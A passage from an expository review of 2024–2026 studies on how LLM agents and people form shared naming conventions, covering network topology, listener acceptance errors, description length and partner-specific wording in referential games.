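### The same word on a different network

Which agents can meet each other occasionally affects which word wins. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed simulated agents with the same stored probabilities on several kinds of network, in populations of 1,000 to 100,000. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run ended in agreement. In 40 of these, the same word won most runs on every network.

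The exceptions both involved GPT-4o. When anyone could meet anyone, "she" beat "he" in 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had four random contacts, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 per cent with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. The reversal became more reliable as the population grew, so chance can't explain it.

Agreement took up to twelve times longer in sparse networks, which fits with Centola and Baronchelli's finding that players with only four contacts each did not agree within 30 rounds. But sparse networks also let Llama 3.1 agents agree on one of the two word pairs they had failed to agree on when any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues found that this depended on agents keeping the same neighbours. Barr's Stay-Switch agents had benefited from small neighbourhoods in much the same way.

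The network also affects how easily a few determined agents can overturn a convention. In the network where agents' numbers of contacts were most unequal, the typical share needed was 3 per cent if the determined agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they held the least connected positions. Any threshold, such as the 25 per cent from the human experiment, therefore holds only for a particular pattern of contact.

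### When a listener accepts the wrong word

In the games described so far, the models chose words. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) gave them only the listener's part in the minimal naming game. They gave the model a list of the words it knew and asked whether to add the speaker's word. A program then applied the game's usual rules, treating "yes" as a success and "no" as a failure.

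A model can err by rejecting a word it knows, so that no agent deletes any words, or by accepting a word it doesn't know and deleting its own vocabulary. The chance that it accepts a known word is π, and the chance that it accepts an unknown one is φ.

With two words left, "ba" and "ku", a leading "ba" gains ground in meetings between agents that know both words and agents that know only "ba". When agents deleted their other words after only a share β of successes, the gain was ¾β − ¼ per meeting. Here π takes the place of β, and mistaken acceptance adds a loss. In a quarter of these meetings, the two-word agent says "ku" to an agent that knows only "ba". If the listener refuses, "ba" loses one exclusive user. If it accepts, both agents end up with only "ku", and the lead of "ba" shrinks by three instead of one. The gain becomes

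¾π − ¼ − ½φ.

This is positive when 3π − 2φ exceeds 1, the condition that De Nobili and colleagues derive.

The three small models behaved differently as listeners. Mistral nearly always answered as the rules require. Llama 3.1, in a much smaller version than Ashery's, accepted unknown words too often. At the highest temperature, the setting for how random a model's output is, it accepted about 55 per cent of known words and, early on, up to half of unknown ones. The formula gives a small loss at those rates, and the group did stall for a long time before it agreed, as the mistaken acceptances became rarer. Phi-3 rarely accepted an unknown word but often refused known ones. At the lowest temperature, its agents accumulated about 34 words each, and 150 of them still hadn't agreed when the run ended.

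The formula predicts less well for Phi-3 at the highest temperature. Phi-3 accepted only about 30 per cent of known words, which the formula treats as too few for a leading word to gain, yet the group agreed quickly. The formula assumes a very large population, and in a group of 150, chance can produce agreement even when the average trend doesn't.

These three types may reflect the wording of the question more than the models themselves. When a word is already on the list, "no" is a sensible answer to "Do we add this word to the list?", but the program needed "yes". De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that the wording could shift the numbers, but they didn't vary it.

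### Two ways to describe a dancer

Agents that only have to choose the same letter can match perfectly without understanding anything, because a letter needs no interpretation. But to follow a description of an unfamiliar shape, a listener has to see the shape as the speaker does. People who repeatedly describe such shapes to each other soon replace long descriptions with short labels, which psychologists regard as conceptual pacts. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Hua and Artzi in which five models did not shorten their descriptions over six rounds.

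*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 agents, and mixed pairs. The players took turns describing ten figures made of simple geometric pieces. They went through all ten five times, and after each description both players learned which figure the speaker had meant and which one the listener had picked.

| | Two people | Two GPT-5 agents | One of each |
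|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, first time through | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Correct choices by the end | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description, first time through | 20 | 58 | in between |
| Words per description by the end | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Descriptions based on an analogy | 68% | 5% | 24% |

Pairs of people and pairs of GPT-5 models both learned to understand each other, but only people did it with fewer words. The GPT-5 pairs made the biggest gain after a single pass through the figures, from 56 to 86 per cent. Very literal label matching could explain this. GPT-5 repeated most of its partner's or its own earlier wording, and a model that can reread the whole game can find an earlier description that resembles the new one and choose the same figure again.

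Mixed pairs, in which a person played with GPT-5, did worst. Jones and colleagues suspected that GPT-5's style was the obstacle, so they wrote a second prompt telling it to use analogies, keep descriptions short and shorten them as the game went on. Its descriptions became as short as people's, and its human partners took it for a person 59 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Mixed pairs also became somewhat more accurate, but remained well below pairs of people, and partners reused each other's words less. Two GPT-5 agents with the same prompt were concise, consistent and accurate.

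People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, although nobody had told them what their partner was. When GPT-5 had the original prompt and was describing figures to a person, a description's success had no detectable effect on whether GPT-5 reused it. In every other combination, a description that had just worked was more likely to be reused than one that had failed.

### Why models don't get to the point

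People have a reason to be brief, since typing and reading take effort. A model has no such reason unless someone gives it one, as Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) did through training in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. A speaker model wrote four descriptions of the same picture, and a listener model tried to identify the picture from each one. Training then favoured the shortest successful description over all the longer ones and all those that had failed.

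The trained speaker then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter while listeners' success rose by 16 per cent. With abstract figures, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. This speaker had been trained for both success and brevity. One trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7 per cent longer over the game, and one trained only for brevity was often misunderstood.

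Training never compared a description with earlier ones in the same game, yet the speaker learned to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. A short description works better once the listener has seen a longer one, so a pressure for brevity at each step is enough to produce the gradual shortening seen in people. This also adds to the evidence that priming alone does not explain why people shorten their descriptions.

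### Shared history or the same habits?

Two GPT-5 agents may use the same words because they agreed on them or because each would have used them anyway. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* separated these explanations by matching a round from one pair with a round from another pair describing the same shape at a similar stage of the game. In these shuffled pairs, both speakers had experience with the shape but had never played together.

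The study compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 pairs of people from an existing set of recordings. It also compared these real pairs with shuffled pairs, whose members had not played together. In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained a word or phrase that the partners shared, but this hardly ever happened in shuffled human pairs. For GPT-5, the figure was about 98 per cent in both real and shuffled pairs.

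The result is less conclusive than it looks, because GPT-5's turns averaged 59 words and people's averaged 7. Two long descriptions of the same shape almost always share some phrase, so the measure, at 98 per cent, was too close to its maximum to show any wording that a particular pair had worked out. A finer measure, of how much shared wording a pair used over time, showed a modest difference between real and shuffled pairs. GPT-5 also had fewer chances to settle on labels, since its games ended as soon as a speaker gave away the answer. Its pairs mentioned each shape 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people.

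Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found a worse problem than a lack of pacts. One partner, the director, described 12 baskets, and the other had to pick them out from 16 and put them in the right order. Each pair did this four times with the same director and could discuss each basket freely. The table shows the average change in accuracy from one round to the next.

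| Director | Matcher | Change per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | +4.0 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | −1.1, possibly chance |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | −15.3 |

When GPT-5.2 directed a person, its descriptions got shorter, as its instructions encouraged, but they also reused fewer of its earlier words for the same basket. People shorten a description by keeping the part that worked, so a listener who remembers "martini glass" will understand "martini". A listener can't use earlier descriptions to understand a short one made of new words.

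### Why the studies disagree

Jones's GPT-5 pairs improved until they were nearly perfect, while Zeng's GPT-5.2 pairs got worse. The tasks differed in ways that matter for matching. Jones's players swapped roles, so each agent could reuse its partner's descriptions as well as its own, and they learned the right answer after every turn. Zeng's directors kept their role, and the pairs had to clear up misunderstandings by talking. Zeng's baskets also had more look-alikes, and Zeng and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning for faster replies. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which caused the different results. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

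The disagreement between Jones and *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* is mostly about what counts as a convention. Jones and colleagues looked for improvement and consistent wording, and found both. The shuffled pairs test whether the wording is specific to a particular pair, and it seems not to be. Both findings can be true, because two copies of one model may learn from the game which description goes with which shape while choosing the same descriptions any other two copies would.

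This helps explain the failure of the mixed pairs. A person might call a shape "the batman", while GPT-5 describes a "three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". Each then has to recognize the shape from the other's description. Copying a partner's label is easy, but it only helps if the label picks out the same shape for both. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to interpret shapes in similar ways before they can build on each other's words.

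Vaduguru's success with human listeners is consistent with this. Before training their model on abstract figures, the team had adjusted its image-processing component using people's descriptions of such figures, so their speaker had learned to see the figures somewhat as people do. Its listeners also chose among only four pictures, compared with ten in Jones's study.

Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, tested whether people's beliefs about a partner are the problem. Twenty people played a game in which two players each type a word at the same time, never reusing a word, until they type the same one. Successful games took 6.4 rounds on average between two people and 8.4 between a person and GPT-4o. Telling players, truly or falsely, that their partner was a person or an AI made no detectable difference. But people chose words less closely related to their partner's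 last word when the partner really was GPT-4o. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o moved towards the other player's word more than a person would, and that people responded by staying near their own. That would make sense, since two players who both move all the way to the other's position still don't match.

Sugden thought most models of learning assume that people interpret things in similar ways. Copies of a single language model do so from the start, as Barr's agents do. This similarity may not matter much when the labels are letters. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of Gemini's decisions to two models from other companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice 95 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini 94 per cent, so a mixed group would probably agree on a letter too. When describing shapes, a mixed group might split into camps, each using labels that its own members find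 obvious. An experimenter could test this by having several different models describe figures to one another in changing pairs.
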